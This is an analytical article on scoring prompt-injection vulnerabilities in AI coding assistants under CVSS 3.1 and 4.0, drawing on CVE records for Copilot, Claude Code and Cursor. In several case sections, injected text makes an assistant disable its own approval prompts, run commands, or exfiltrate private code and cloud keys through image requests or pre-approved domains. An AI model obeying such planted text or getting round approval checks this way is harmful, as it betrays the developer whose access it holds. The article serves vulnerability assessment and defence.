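Suppose the hidden instructions have to be in a company's private bug tracker, where only employees can write. Privileges Required becomes Low, its weight drops from 0.85 to 0.62, and exploitability falls from 2.84 to 2.07:

$$5.87 + 2.07 = 7.94 \rightarrow 8.0$$

The example flaw stays "high". If only an administrator could plant the text, it would score 6.8, which is "medium".

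Microsoft assigned the first of these strings, and a score of 8.0, to CVE-2025-64660, a flaw that let an "authorized attacker" run code over a network. *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory on the website of the security firm STAR Labs, describes the flaw in one sentence without specifying what kind of access the attacker needed.

When the attacker needs an account on the bug tracker, FIRST's wording allows either None or Low for Privileges Required. The definition of None refers to the vulnerable system, and a tracker account gives no access to the developer's machine, so a scorer who reads it literally could keep None and publish 8.8. Low seems closer to the purpose of the metric, because getting an account is a real obstacle for an outsider.

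On public sites such as GitHub, anyone can open a free account and file a bug report, which raises the question of whether such an account counts as a required privilege. *Privileges Required*, by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, says that under version 4.0, accounts people can create for themselves generally don't count, as long as the attacker can obtain the access as part of the attack. The version 3.1 definition has no such sentence, so scorers using it have to decide for themselves, and their decision changes the score by 0.8.

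The attacker's existing access also affects the impact ratings, because only new access counts. If the assistant could only edit the project's code, a colleague who can already read and edit that code would gain nothing by planting the hidden text, and the score would be 0. An outsider who planted the same text would gain the ability to edit the code, which makes Integrity High and gives a score of 6.5.

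In the example flaw, the score of 8.0 stands because the colleague gains access to the developer's personal keys and the rest of the developer's machine, which were out of reach before. If an attacker starts with partial access and ends with full access, FIRST has the scorer rate the final state, so Confidentiality doesn't drop to Low because a colleague could already see a few confidential files. The scorer must assume the same attacker throughout, since combining an outsider's lack of privileges with an insider's gains, or the reverse, describes an attack that nobody can carry out.

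### What a developer's account reaches

GitHub warned in August 2025 that prompt injection in coding assistants could expose confidential files and GitHub tokens or lead to sensitive actions, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. A working developer's account usually has access to much more. The table applies FIRST's general definitions to five things an assistant commonly holds, and a scorer could dispute some entries.

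| What the account reaches | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | High if the code is private, None if it is public | High, since altered code can end up in a released product | None, because FIRST counts deleted files under Integrity |
| Access tokens for services such as GitHub | High | High if the token allows changes | Usually None |
| SSH keys, which log their holder in to servers | High | High if the login allows changes | High if the attacker can shut a server down |
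| Cloud credentials | High | High if they allow changes | High if they allow the attacker to stop services |
| Build systems, which turn code into finished releases | High if they store secrets | High, since the attacker can alter what customers install | High if the attacker can block all releases |

The Confidentiality rating is the easiest to defend. FIRST's examples of a High loss are the theft of an administrator's password and of a web server's private encryption keys, and SSH keys and cloud credentials are similar. FIRST reserves Low for leaks whose contents the attacker can't control, or that are limited and do no direct, serious harm. An attacker who can tell a model what to look for has a great deal of control over what leaks.

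For Integrity, one altered line in a script that builds a company's software could be serious enough for a High rating.

Of the three impact metrics, Availability has the weakest case for a High rating, because even deleting the developer's whole project doesn't count towards it. High is still defensible for the example flaw, since an attacker who can run commands can also stop programs, fill the disk or lock the developer out, though few other people depend on one developer's laptop. Rating Availability Low would reduce the score only to 8.3.

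Most of the integrity and availability losses in the last four rows would occur on other systems, which CVSS treats separately. The example flaw's three High ratings come only from losses on the developer's own machine.

### CVE-2025-53773, metric by metric

Microsoft published CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, on 12 August 2025. The attack began with instructions planted in source code files. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* explains that Copilot could modify a project's files, including the editor's settings file, without the user's approval. The planted instructions made Copilot change a setting to turn off the approval prompts, so it could then run commands without asking.

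The official record contains very little of this. GCVE (2025) reproduces Microsoft's description, a single sentence about command injection that "allows an unauthorized attacker to execute code locally". Microsoft mentions neither injected text nor settings, and only the product name suggests that a language model was involved. Microsoft scored the flaw 7.8.

Microsoft explained its ratings for two of the eight base metrics in its advisory, which CIRCL's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025) reproduces. User Interaction is Required because a user has to trigger the payload in the application. Attack Vector is Local because, in Microsoft's view, the word "remote" in the flaw's title refers to the attacker's location, while the attack takes place on the victim's machine.

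The reasons for the other six metrics have to be inferred. Privileges Required is None, which matches "unauthorized" in the description, since someone who writes text into a file that a developer later opens needs no account on the developer's computer. Attack Complexity is Low, so Microsoft presumably expected the attack to work repeatedly. Scope is Unchanged, which fits damage that stays within what the developer's account controls. The three impact metrics are High because an attacker who can run commands as the developer can read, alter or disrupt what that account can access. CISA similarly marked the technical impact "total".

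The arithmetic differs from that of the example flaw in one factor:

$$8.22 \times 0.55 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 = 1.83$$

$$5.87 + 1.83 = 7.70 \rightarrow 7.8$$

(The unrounded sum is 7.708, which Roundup raises to 7.8.) The one-point difference comes entirely from scoring the attack vector as Local instead of Network. Under FIRST's guidance, a malicious PDF that takes over the account of the person who opens it gets the same eight metric values. Microsoft in effect scored a prompt injection as a malicious document, which is reasonable at least for privileges and impact.

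### Approval prompts that someone has switched off

The commands in CVE-2025-53773 ran only once the approval prompts were off, so the flaw is a useful test of FIRST's rule about configurations. Under the version 3.1 specification, scorers should assume whatever configuration an attack needs. Only FIRST's User Guide makes an exception for unreasonable configurations, such as those with security features disabled.

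The guide doesn't rule this flaw out, even though the attack depends on a security feature being disabled. The developer had left the prompts on, and the injected text turned them off. The changed setting is therefore a step in the attack, and a scorer doesn't need to assume a special configuration. Microsoft's score is justified under either of FIRST's two documents.

The rule has more effect on a flaw that works only for developers who have turned the prompts off themselves. The example flaw would keep its 8.8 under the specification alone, but under the guide a vendor could argue that those users had chosen an unreasonable configuration and that there was nothing to score. FIRST's glossary defines "reasonable" partly by what informed people would consider "ordinary or usual in the circumstances". If the vendor offers unattended operation as a normal way to work, and many developers use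 it, the configuration seems to meet that definition.

Neither answer is very satisfactory, because the base score doesn't account for how common a configuration is. A scorer who accepts the configuration publishes 8.8 even if only one user in fifty works that way, and a scorer who rejects it publishes nothing even if half do.

A scorer could also rate only the disabled safeguard, not the commands. For CVE-2025-53773, that would give a score of 5.5, with Integrity rated High and Confidentiality and Availability rated None. Microsoft seems to have done something like this with CVE-2025-62453, a Copilot flaw in which poor checking of AI output let an attacker bypass a security feature. STAR Labs lists it at 5.0, with Integrity as the only loss.

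Six months later Microsoft gave the same label, "security feature bypass", to CVE-2026-41109. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) lists that flaw with all three losses at High and the same base string as the example flaw, so it scores 8.8. About 2.3 of the 3.8 points separating it from the earlier bypass come from the impact ratings, and the rest from easier exploitation. The earlier bypass may really have led to that much less harm, or the scorers may have stopped tracing the consequences at different points. Microsoft's descriptions are too short to tell which.

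### Flaws that only leak data

The example flaw drops to 6.5 if the attacker can read the developer's files but can't change anything or run commands. The attacker still starts with no privileges and the assistant is still a confused deputy, but the reduced impact alone lowers the rating from near the top of "high" to "medium".

STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave that score and string to CVE-2026-50519, a flaw in Copilot Chat for Visual Studio Code caused by an insecure default setting. Microsoft shipped that setting, so the configuration can't be called unreasonable.

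CVE-2026-45482 has the same title and description, word for word. Both vulnerabilities are described as letting an attacker "disclose information over a network". But STAR Labs lists Microsoft's score for this one as 8.4, with a Local attack vector, no user interaction and all three losses High. If Confidentiality were the only loss, the score would be 6.2. Customers can check the arithmetic from the published vector string, but they can't tell whether the description leaves out most of the damage or the string overstates it.

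Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can fetch web pages and normally asks the user before contacting a new site, but Anthropic had pre-approved the domain of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that the approval covered every address on the domain, including pages that an attacker controlled. Injected text could make the assistant send requests to those pages, and the attacker could recover data from the traces the requests left on the site. This could leak anything Claude Code had access to, such as files, command output, or environment variables (named values that programs read when they start, which often hold access keys).

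GitHub issued the CVE-2026-54316 record in June 2026 and scored it only under version 4.0, at 6.0. Its metric values match the example flaw's version 4.0 string, including None for Privileges Required, except that Attack Requirements is Present and the only impact counted is loss of confidentiality in the vulnerable system. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* also lists information disclosure as the primary impact. CISA called the technical impact "partial", whereas it had called that of CVE-2025-53773 "total".

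The two flaws are more alike than one would expect from scores 1.8 points apart, even allowing for the different versions of CVSS. In both, the attacker's text reached the model, and the product let the model take an action that should have required the user's approval. Copilot let the model change a file that controlled approval prompts, and Claude Code let it contact a site without prompting the user. The scores differ partly because the Copilot flaw let the attacker run commands, while the Claude Code flaw let the attacker steal data.

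### CamoLeak

In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found a leak in GitHub Copilot Chat, the version of the assistant built into GitHub's website. The firm's *CamoLeak* describes an attacker who hides instructions in the description of a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code. When another user asks Copilot Chat about the proposal, it also reads the hidden text. Copilot has the same permissions as the person asking, so it can read that person's private repositories.

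The stolen data left through images that GitHub's own servers fetched, bypassing a rule meant to stop the user's browser from loading images from outside sites. In tests, the researcher obtained the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. He also had Copilot search a victim's entire codebase for Amazon cloud keys and send back the result. An attacker who can order a search like that controls what leaks, so a Confidentiality rating of High is hard to dispute.

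GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat by 14 August 2025, which fixed the flaw. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) lists a press article about the flaw dated 8 October.

Legit Security gives CamoLeak a score of 9.6 but no vector string, so nobody can recompute it. Under version 3.1, a flaw that compromises only confidentiality can't score above 8.6, even if the damage reaches other systems. If 9.6 is a version 3.1 score, whoever calculated it must have counted something besides the leak, most likely integrity, because Legit Security also says that the attacker had full control over Copilot's answers and could make it recommend malicious code. A developer would still have to accept the recommendation, so a High rating for Integrity is less certain than one for Confidentiality.

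CamoLeak doesn't appear to have a CVE record either. VPNCentral gives its number as CVE-2025-59145, but the CVE Program's record for that number, *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), describes an incident unrelated to Copilot, in which someone took over an account and added malicious code to a small JavaScript package.

### Whether a stolen key counts as everything it opens

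A leaked access key is a loss of confidentiality, but people steal keys to use them. If a scorer also counted what the attacker could do with the key, the score for a leak from the example flaw could rise from 6.5 back to 8.8.

FIRST's two password examples are the best guidance available. The password stolen from a web server counted only as a loss of confidentiality, while the one stolen by an existing user of the machine was rated High for confidentiality, integrity and availability because that user could log in with it. The score therefore depends on whether the facts already established about the flaw show that the attacker can use the credential.

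An SSH key on a developer's machine resembles the web server's password if it is for a server inside a company network, since an outsider may have no way to reach that server. A key for a public cloud service is closer to the second example, because such services normally accept logins from anywhere on the internet at publicly known addresses. The comparison is inexact because FIRST's second attacker does all the damage on the machine that has the flaw, whereas an attacker with a cloud key does it on someone else's system.

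Scorers still have decent reasons to stop at confidentiality. They rarely know which keys a typical developer keeps, whether those keys are still valid or how much access they give, and FIRST limits impact to outcomes the scorer is confident about. FIRST also already takes some account of stolen credentials in the Confidentiality rating. The loss of a single password can make Confidentiality High, where an equally small leak of harmless data would make it Low. For the example flaw, that raises the score from 4.3 to 6.5. Adding Integrity because the password allows changes would count part of the same consequence twice.

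FIRST's User Guide lets a scorer combine two vulnerabilities if exploiting the first makes the second possible. The scorer takes the easier exploitability values from one and the worse impact values from the other. In the guide's illustration, a remote flaw with three Low impacts leads to a local flaw with three High ones, and the combined string happens to match the example flaw's. But the rule doesn't apply to a cloud service that accepts a valid key, because the service is working correctly and has no second vulnerability to add to the chain.

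Stopping at confidentiality is probably the better default, and GitHub did so for Claude Code by rating every loss outside the vulnerable system as None. Going further would be reasonable if a record named a particular credential and showed that an outsider could use it. The default has a drawback, however, because High is the top rating and can't distinguish one serious leak from another. Under version 3.1, a scorer would give 6.5 whether an assistant exposed one company's unreleased source code or the keys to all of that company's cloud servers.

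## How far away the attacker is and what the user must do

Two scorers can agree on everything the attacker gains from the example flaw and still publish scores two points apart. Attack Vector and User Interaction leave them that much room. The example flaw has the values Network and Required. A scorer who changes Attack Vector to Local gets 7.8, the score Microsoft gave CVE-2025-53773. A scorer who keeps Network but decides that the attack needs no user gets a higher exploitability figure, 3.89 instead of 2.84:

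$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 3.89$$

$$5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76 \rightarrow 9.8$$

This moves the flaw from "high" to "critical". The table gives the example flaw's score for every plausible pair of answers. Version 4.0 splits version 3.1's single value, Required, into Passive and Active.

| Attack Vector | User Interaction | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None | 9.8 | 9.3 |
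| Network | Passive | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Network | Active | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Local | None | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Local | Passive | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Local | Active | 7.8 | 8.4 |

Five of the six version 4.0 scores lie within 0.3 of each other because their vectors belong to the same MacroVector. When user interaction is passive, choosing Network instead of Local changes the score by a full point in version 3.1 but by only 0.2 in version 4.0. The version 4.0 score depends most on whether a network attack requires any user interaction.

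### Which program receives the malicious text

FIRST gives scorers two rules for malicious content from the internet. If one program receives the content and passes it to a separate program that has the flaw, Attack Vector is Local. FIRST's example is a browser that downloads an office document, saves it to disk and starts a word processor to open it. If the flawed program itself receives the content, Attack Vector is Network, as when the flaw is in the browser or one of its extensions.

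Two of FIRST's published examples show how fine this distinction is. A flaw in Adobe Acrobat lets a malicious PDF run code when someone opens it, and FIRST rates it Local, with a score of 7.8. A flaw in the Chrome browser lets a malicious image inside a PDF run code, and FIRST rates it Network, with a score of 8.8. In both cases the victim opens an attacker's PDF and the attacker gains control of a program on the victim's machine. The Chrome flaw has the same vector string as the example flaw, and the Acrobat flaw has the same vector string as the example flaw's Local variant. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) used both of FIRST's examples in a survey of people who score flaws, reported in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*.

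A poisoned repository that a developer downloads resembles the Acrobat case. Git, the standard tool for copying code projects, brings the files onto the machine, and the assistant later reads them from disk. It would read them the same way if they had come on a USB stick, so Local is the better answer. The case is less clear when the developer asks the assistant to download the repository. The assistant will probably do this by running Git, and the scorer has to decide whether Git is then a separate program or part of the assistant. Under version 3.1, the score can differ by a full point depending on whether the developer or the assistant runs Git, although the attacker does the same thing in both cases.

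The example flaw resembles the Chrome case, because the assistant requests the web page and receives the hidden text over its own connection. Like Chrome, the assistant doesn't wait for incoming traffic, so an outsider's inability to connect to it isn't a reason to score the two differently.

A more serious objection is that, elsewhere in its version 4.0 guide, FIRST tells scorers to choose Local for flaws that require a user to download or receive malicious content that could also arrive locally. Hidden instructions work as well in a saved file as on a live page, so a strict reader could choose Local and score the example flaw 7.8. But browsers can open saved files too, so that reading would also make many browser flaws Local, which would contradict FIRST's own browser example. Network therefore seems right for the example flaw as long as the assistant fetches the page. If the developer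 saves the page and asks the assistant to read the file, Local is better.

Messages from connected services are harder to score. Many assistants reach chat services, bug trackers and databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A program called an MCP server provides each connection. Suppose an attacker posts a message in a chat channel, and an MCP server on the developer's machine collects it and passes it to the assistant. Under a literal reading of FIRST's rule, the attack vector is Local, because the program that received the message is separate from the one with the flaw.

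However, Network is the more natural Attack Vector value, whether or not the MCP server runs on another company's computers. The developer attached the server to the assistant to extend what it could do, and CVSS defines a system broadly enough to include both programs. If the server does run on another company's computers, the assistant itself also receives the message over the network. Local would fit if the message reached the disk first, for example in a nightly export that the assistant read the next morning.

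FIRST also tells scorers to choose Network whenever an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if the attacker doesn't launch it over a network. Its example is a local attacker who tricks a program into sending confidential data to an outside server. A downloaded repository that makes an assistant send out the developer's files is therefore a Network attack and scores 6.5, whereas a scorer who considered only how the repository arrived would call it Local and give it 5.5. An attack that runs commands on the developer's machine may need no outgoing connection, in which case it stays Local and scores 7.8.

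### Whether an ordinary request counts as interaction

Suppose a developer asks the assistant to summarise a bug report that contains hidden instructions. User Interaction could reasonably be rated None, because the developer did nothing unusual and nobody had to lure them to the report. Anyone who uses an assistant every day will eventually make a request like this, so the attacker can plant the text and wait.

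FIRST has already rejected that argument for stored cross-site scripting, an older kind of attack in which an attacker plants code on a legitimate website and the code runs in every visitor's browser. Those visitors also do nothing unusual, but FIRST rates User Interaction as Required in version 3.1 because the victim has to go to the page. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification, lists most attacks of this kind under Passive.

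Passive is the best fit, because the developer hasn't seen the hidden instructions and almost any request that made the assistant read the bug report would have served the attacker. A scorer could argue for Active, since the developer consciously chose that report, but in FIRST's examples of Active the user has to handle something in a particular way, such as importing a file in a specific manner or submitting a specific string to a web application. Active would be right if the attack worked only when the developer pasted in text that the attacker had supplied.

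The correct User Interaction value is None for an assistant that starts work automatically, for instance whenever someone files a new bug report. An outsider can then trigger the attack alone, and the example flaw scores 9.8 under version 3.1 or 9.3 under version 4.0.

Many products can run either attended or unattended. The rule that scorers assume whatever configuration an attack needs favours a User Interaction value of None if unattended operation is a normal option. FIRST lets scorers publish several base scores for one flaw when the scores differ between product versions, platforms or operating systems, if they explain where each applies. If they publish only one, it must be the highest. FIRST's list doesn't include differences between attended and unattended operation, but customers would learn more from two labelled scores than from a single 9.8 that many of them could ignore.

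### Whether clicking "approve" counts as active

If an attack can't continue until the user accepts an approval prompt, the interaction is Active under version 4.0, because FIRST lists accepting a prompt as an example of Active interaction.

Approving a command is Active interaction even when the user does it with little thought, because the metric depends on what the user has to do, whether or not they understand the danger. There is a case for Passive. A developer may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon, the harmful command may look like all the others, and a habitual click comes close to the involuntary action that Passive covers. But people have always clicked through warnings about files without reading them, and FIRST still put those warnings on the Active list. A trust prompt, which asks once at the start whether the user trusts a whole project, is also Active if the attack needs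 the user to accept it, though a vendor might then deny that the product has a vulnerability at all.

Whether a user has to be involved affects the score much more than how much that user gets to decide. For the example flaw, changing User Interaction from Passive to Active lowers the version 4.0 score from 8.7 to 8.6, and version 3.1 doesn't distinguish between the two. Adding an approval prompt that attackers can get users to accept therefore lowers the score by at most 0.1. If the assistant runs the same commands with nobody present, the score rises from 8.7 to 9.3.

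### Whether the assistant can be the user

FIRST's wording allows another reading. The User Interaction metric covers the need for "a human user, other than the attacker", but FIRST then asks whether "a separate user (or user-initiated process)" must take part. An assistant is a process that a user normally starts. On this reading, even an assistant running unattended overnight counts as user interaction, since the attack can't happen without it. Almost no prompt injection could then be rated None, and the example flaw could never reach 9.8.

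The assistant's own activity should not count as user interaction, mainly because the definition refers to a "separate" participant. In the example flaw, the assistant is the vulnerable system, so it isn't separate. Exploiting any software flaw requires the program to be running, and if that counted as interaction, None would hardly ever apply. FIRST's definition of None also refers only to human users.

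The phrase makes more sense when the flaw is in another program that the assistant calls. For example, a developer might start an assistant that passes an image from a project to a conversion tool, and the tool might then run malicious code hidden in the image. In this case, the assistant is separate from the flawed program. This resembles one of FIRST's Passive examples, running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the system. A scorer could reasonably choose Passive for the image tool even if the developer never knew that the image existed.

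The model can't count as the user in scoring because FIRST specifies a "human", even though the attacker has to persuade the model much as a fraudster persuades a person. That similarity explains why prompt injection feels like social engineering, and it may be another reason some people want to call the model the user.

### CVE-2025-59536 in Claude Code

Claude Code shows a trust prompt when it starts in a new project. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the official record for CVE-2025-59536, describes a bug that let a project's code run before the user accepted that prompt. The attack worked only if the user started Claude Code in an untrusted directory. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 1.0.111.

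GitHub issued the record on 3 October 2025 and scored the flaw 8.7 under version 4.0. The flaw has the same version 4.0 vector string as the example flaw, although the attack, as GitHub describes it, doesn't require the model to read or obey anything. GitHub filed the flaw under code injection, and in the earlier sorting it is closer to an ordinary software flaw or a missing check than to a model-mediated attack.

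GitHub's choice of Passive is well supported, because the developer only had to start the program and the code ran without further consent. A scorer could argue for Active because of the earlier download, since FIRST's examples of Active include placing files in a specific directory before executing code. That would lower the score by 0.1. If the code had run only after the developer accepted the prompt, Passive would have been hard to justify, and Anthropic could have argued that the product did what the user agreed to.

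Network is harder to defend as the Attack Vector. Git or a browser normally brings a project onto the developer's machine, and Claude Code opens it from disk. Under FIRST's rule for separate programs, the Attack Vector is then Local, which would lower the version 4.0 score from 8.7 to 8.5. The version 3.1 score would fall further, from 8.8 to 7.8. vuln.today's *Claude Code CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists that 8.8 with a version 3.1 string identical to the example flaw's. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) shows the 8.7 and the 8.8 together, so readers see two close scores and no sign that the Attack Vector is open to dispute.

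GitHub may have reasoned that untrusted projects nearly always come from the internet. Wunder and colleagues point out that FIRST, in its scored examples for version 3.1, also recommends Network if the victim could load the malicious file either over a network or from local media, which could lend that reasoning some support. Microsoft chose Local for a similar flaw, CVE-2025-53773, where the attacker's text was in a project's source files. The version 3.1 strings for the two flaws are otherwise identical, so the Claude Code flaw scores a full point higher only because the two organisations chose different Attack Vector values.

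### CVE-2025-54135 in Cursor

The security firm Aim Labs found a flaw in the code editor Cursor and called it CurXecute. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) is the official record. Cursor asked for approval before its assistant edited certain sensitive files, but not before it created new ones. If a project had no settings file for MCP connections, injected text could make the assistant create one, and this led to commands running on the developer's machine. Aim Labs told The Hacker News, in *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025), that the danger arises when someone connects Cursor to an MCP server that fetches untrusted outside data.

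The Hacker News reported a score of 8.6, the same score as in GitHub's record. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135* reproduces NVD's vector string, which scores 9.8. NVD added that string on 25 August 2025, about three weeks after GitHub published the record, according to the change history in cvefeed.io's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025).

| Metric | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network |
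| Attack Complexity | High | Low |
| Privileges Required | Low | None |
| User Interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | High, High, High | High, High, High |
| Published score | 8.6 | 9.8 |

GitHub's published number doesn't match its own string. With Scope Changed, the impact figure is 6.05 and exploitability is 1.78:

$$1.08 \times (6.05 + 1.78) = 8.45 \rightarrow 8.5$$

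cvelogic.com's *CVE-2025-54135* gives 8.5 for the same string. A reader who compares pages can therefore find three scores for one flaw, and one of the differences is simply an error of 0.1.

Attack Complexity accounts for most of the real difference. Changing it to Low in GitHub's string raises the score from 8.5 to 9.9. Then changing Privileges Required to None raises it to the maximum of 10.0, and changing Scope to Unchanged lowers it to 9.8. The effect of each change depends on the order of the changes, but Attack Complexity has the largest effect in every order.

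Both scorers rated Attack Vector as Network and User Interaction as None. Network is reasonable for a message that Cursor receives through a live connection. The None rating is more doubtful, because a developer would normally have to ask Cursor for something before it read the outside message. GitHub wrote in its description that the commands ran "without user approval", and both scorers may have taken this to mean that the user played no part, but approval is only one kind of interaction.

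If User Interaction were Required, NVD's string would match the example flaw's and score 8.8, and GitHub's would score 8.0. NVD's "critical" rating therefore depends on User Interaction being None, which neither scorer disputed. Agreement between two scorers is weak evidence when both worked from the same short description.

GitHub's choice of None looks less like a settled policy when compared with its records for other Cursor flaws from the same week. vuln.today's *Cursor CVE-2025-54131* (2025) lists a command injection flaw that GitHub scored 6.4, with User Interaction rated as Required.

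For CVE-2025-54136, the attacker is someone who can change a shared repository. After a collaborator accepts a harmless MCP configuration, the attacker replaces it with a malicious one without triggering a new prompt. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) gives NVD's score as 8.8, with User Interaction rated None. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) shows another score, 7.2, which also rates User Interaction as None and differs only in rating Privileges Required as High instead of Low.

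The user interaction rating of None is defensible if the collaborator's earlier acceptance counts as part of the target's condition before the attack, since the collaborator agreed to something harmless. But the rating still seems to overstate how easy the attack is, because someone presumably has to open the changed project before anything runs. If that counts as user interaction, NVD's score would be 8.0.

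### How often scorers disagree

NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* describes how NVD measures how closely scores from other organisations, called CNAs, match its own. An NVD analyst scores each flaw, working mainly from the public description and the links in the CVE record, and a second, usually more experienced, analyst reviews the result. NVD then takes the CNA's 40 latest scored records and compares the CNA's vector string with its own for each record, metric by metric. Version 3.1 has eight base metrics, so this gives 320 pairs of values.

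NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) shows that GitHub's answers matched NVD's in 262 of the 320 pairs, or 81.9%. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, had a similar rate, with 140 matches out of 176, or 79.5%, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026).

A match rate of 82% per metric sounds better than it is, because one different answer is enough to change a score. Only three of GitHub's 40 records had the same answers as NVD's on all eight metrics. The 58 mismatches were distributed as follows:

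| Metric | Mismatches in 40 records |
|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 19 |
| Scope | 10 |
| Privileges Required | 8 |
| Integrity | 8 |
| User Interaction | 5 |
| Confidentiality | 4 |
| Availability | 4 |
| Attack Vector | 0 |

In all 19 disagreements over Attack Complexity, GitHub had chosen High and NVD chose Low. NVD explained each time that its analyst had found no race condition, no implementation-specific secret and no need for the attacker to get into the network path. GitHub had rated Attack Complexity High in 23 of the 40 records, so NVD disagreed with most of its High ratings. The change to CurXecute's Attack Complexity fits this pattern.

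In four of the five disagreements over User Interaction, NVD changed GitHub's Required to None because its analyst found no mention of interaction. If a CNA knows that a user must act but leaves this out of the description, NVD's score will be too high. In the fifth case, NVD changed None to Required, but its stated reason was that the attacker doesn't need to rely on a user, so either the value or the reason is probably a mistake.

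The scorers never disagreed over Attack Vector in the 40 records, but this may not mean that they find the metric easy. NVD's analysts read descriptions that GitHub published, and a description often shows how its writer pictured the attack. The records also cover all kinds of software, and many of the flaws may not involve an intermediate program that scorers could disagree about.

Wunder and colleagues tested the question more directly. In the winter of 2020–21, they recruited 196 active CVSS users, who had an average of 6.5 years of experience with it. They randomly split the participants into two groups, and everyone in a group scored the same four flaws under version 3.1, using the same short descriptions. One group's set included the Chrome and Acrobat flaws, and the other's included two cross-site scripting flaws, one stored and one reflected. The reflected flaw requires the victim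 to follow a malicious link.

| Flaw | Metric | FIRST's answer | Participants who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | about 70% |
| Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | about 60% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% |

Nearly all the remaining participants rated the Chrome flaw Local (about 30% of all participants) and the Acrobat flaw Network (about 40%). For stored cross-site scripting, agreement was only 0.02 on a scale where 1 means everyone gave the same answer. Participants also split about 60 to 40 over Scope on every flaw where the researchers examined it.

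If scorers split over the example flaw's Attack Vector as they did for Chrome, and over its User Interaction as they did for stored cross-site scripting, two scorers chosen at random would agree on both metrics only about 30% of the time. This assumes that the two answers are independent. The real figure could be higher or lower, since nobody in the survey scored a coding assistant.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored earlier, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% placed at least one of the earlier flaws in a different severity band. Of the 27 people who rescored the Acrobat flaw, six moved it up, six moved it down and 15 kept it where it was. This looks more like noise than like people learning the rules, which would have pushed most of the changes in one direction.

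Participants with more years of CVSS experience did not match FIRST's answers measurably more often. Those who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Published scores may be more consistent than the survey's, because scorers at work usually know more about the flaw, and more than half of the participants reported that colleagues always or often check their scores. The participants were also volunteers, many recruited through mailing lists, Reddit and news articles. Even so, they were scoring familiar kinds of flaws for which FIRST had already published guidance, while people scoring flaws in coding assistants have to work by analogy.

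Vendors could settle some of these disputes by publishing a sentence of reasoning for each of the two metrics. Microsoft did so for CVE-2025-53773, so readers who disagree with its choice of Local can see the reasoning and recompute the score. GitHub's records for the Claude Code and Cursor flaws contain only the values. A reader who doubts them is now less likely to find a second score from NVD. Correcting a record may not lead to one either, because NVD will reanalyse a changed record only if the change "materially impacts" the details NVD adds, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

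## Damage beyond the assistant itself

Scope is another metric on which scorers often disagree, and for the example flaw it decides between "high" and "critical". The score is 8.8 as long as the damage stays under one security authority. If the damage reaches something under a different authority, Scope is Changed and version 3.1 uses its other pair of equations:

$$1.08 \times (6.048 + 2.835) = 9.59 \rightarrow 9.6$$

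Most of the increase, about 0.7, comes from the factor of 1.08, and the larger impact figure adds less than 0.2. If the assistant also works unattended, the formula gives 10.73 and caps the score at 10.0. Version 4.0 has no Scope metric, but rating losses on other systems as High has a similar effect.

| Example flaw | 3.1, Scope Unchanged | 3.1, Scope Changed | 4.0, no loss elsewhere | 4.0, three High losses elsewhere |
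|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gives the assistant a task | 8.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| The assistant works unattended | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

Version 4.0 scores depend more on how serious the damage to other systems is. A single High loss on another system raises the example flaw's score from 8.7 to 9.3, while three Low losses leave it at 8.7. Under version 3.1, where only the worse outcome counts, even a modest loss on a second system gives the flaw the full increase to 9.6. FIRST makes an exception only for negligible effects.

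### Where FIRST draws the line

In both versions, the scorer has to decide whether the harm crossed a security boundary. According to FIRST's version 3.1 guide, this commonly happens when the flawed component and the harmed one belong to different systems with different security authorities, or when an artificial barrier, such as a sandbox, separates them. For example, if a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker read or delete files on the host computer, Scope is Changed.

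Two of FIRST's other examples are closer to a coding assistant. In one, a victim opens a malicious document in a simple PDF reader, and the attacker gains access to other files on the same machine without crossing a boundary. In the other, a web application lets users read and change pages only in its own folders, so the harm does cross a boundary if a flaw lets a malicious user reach unrelated operating system files.

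Both attackers get files they should not have, but the web application has its own rules about who may access what, while the PDF reader relies on the operating system's. In FIRST's examples, the PDF reader must have no authorization functions that would amount to a separate security domain, and the web application must give its users no legitimate way to access the operating system's files.

In another of FIRST's examples, an application gives users restricted access to shared resources, such as system files, and an attacker gets more access than the restrictions allow. FIRST counts no harm to another system in this case because "there is already a valid path across the trust boundary". This example matters for coding assistants because they normally access the developer's files and run the developer's programs.

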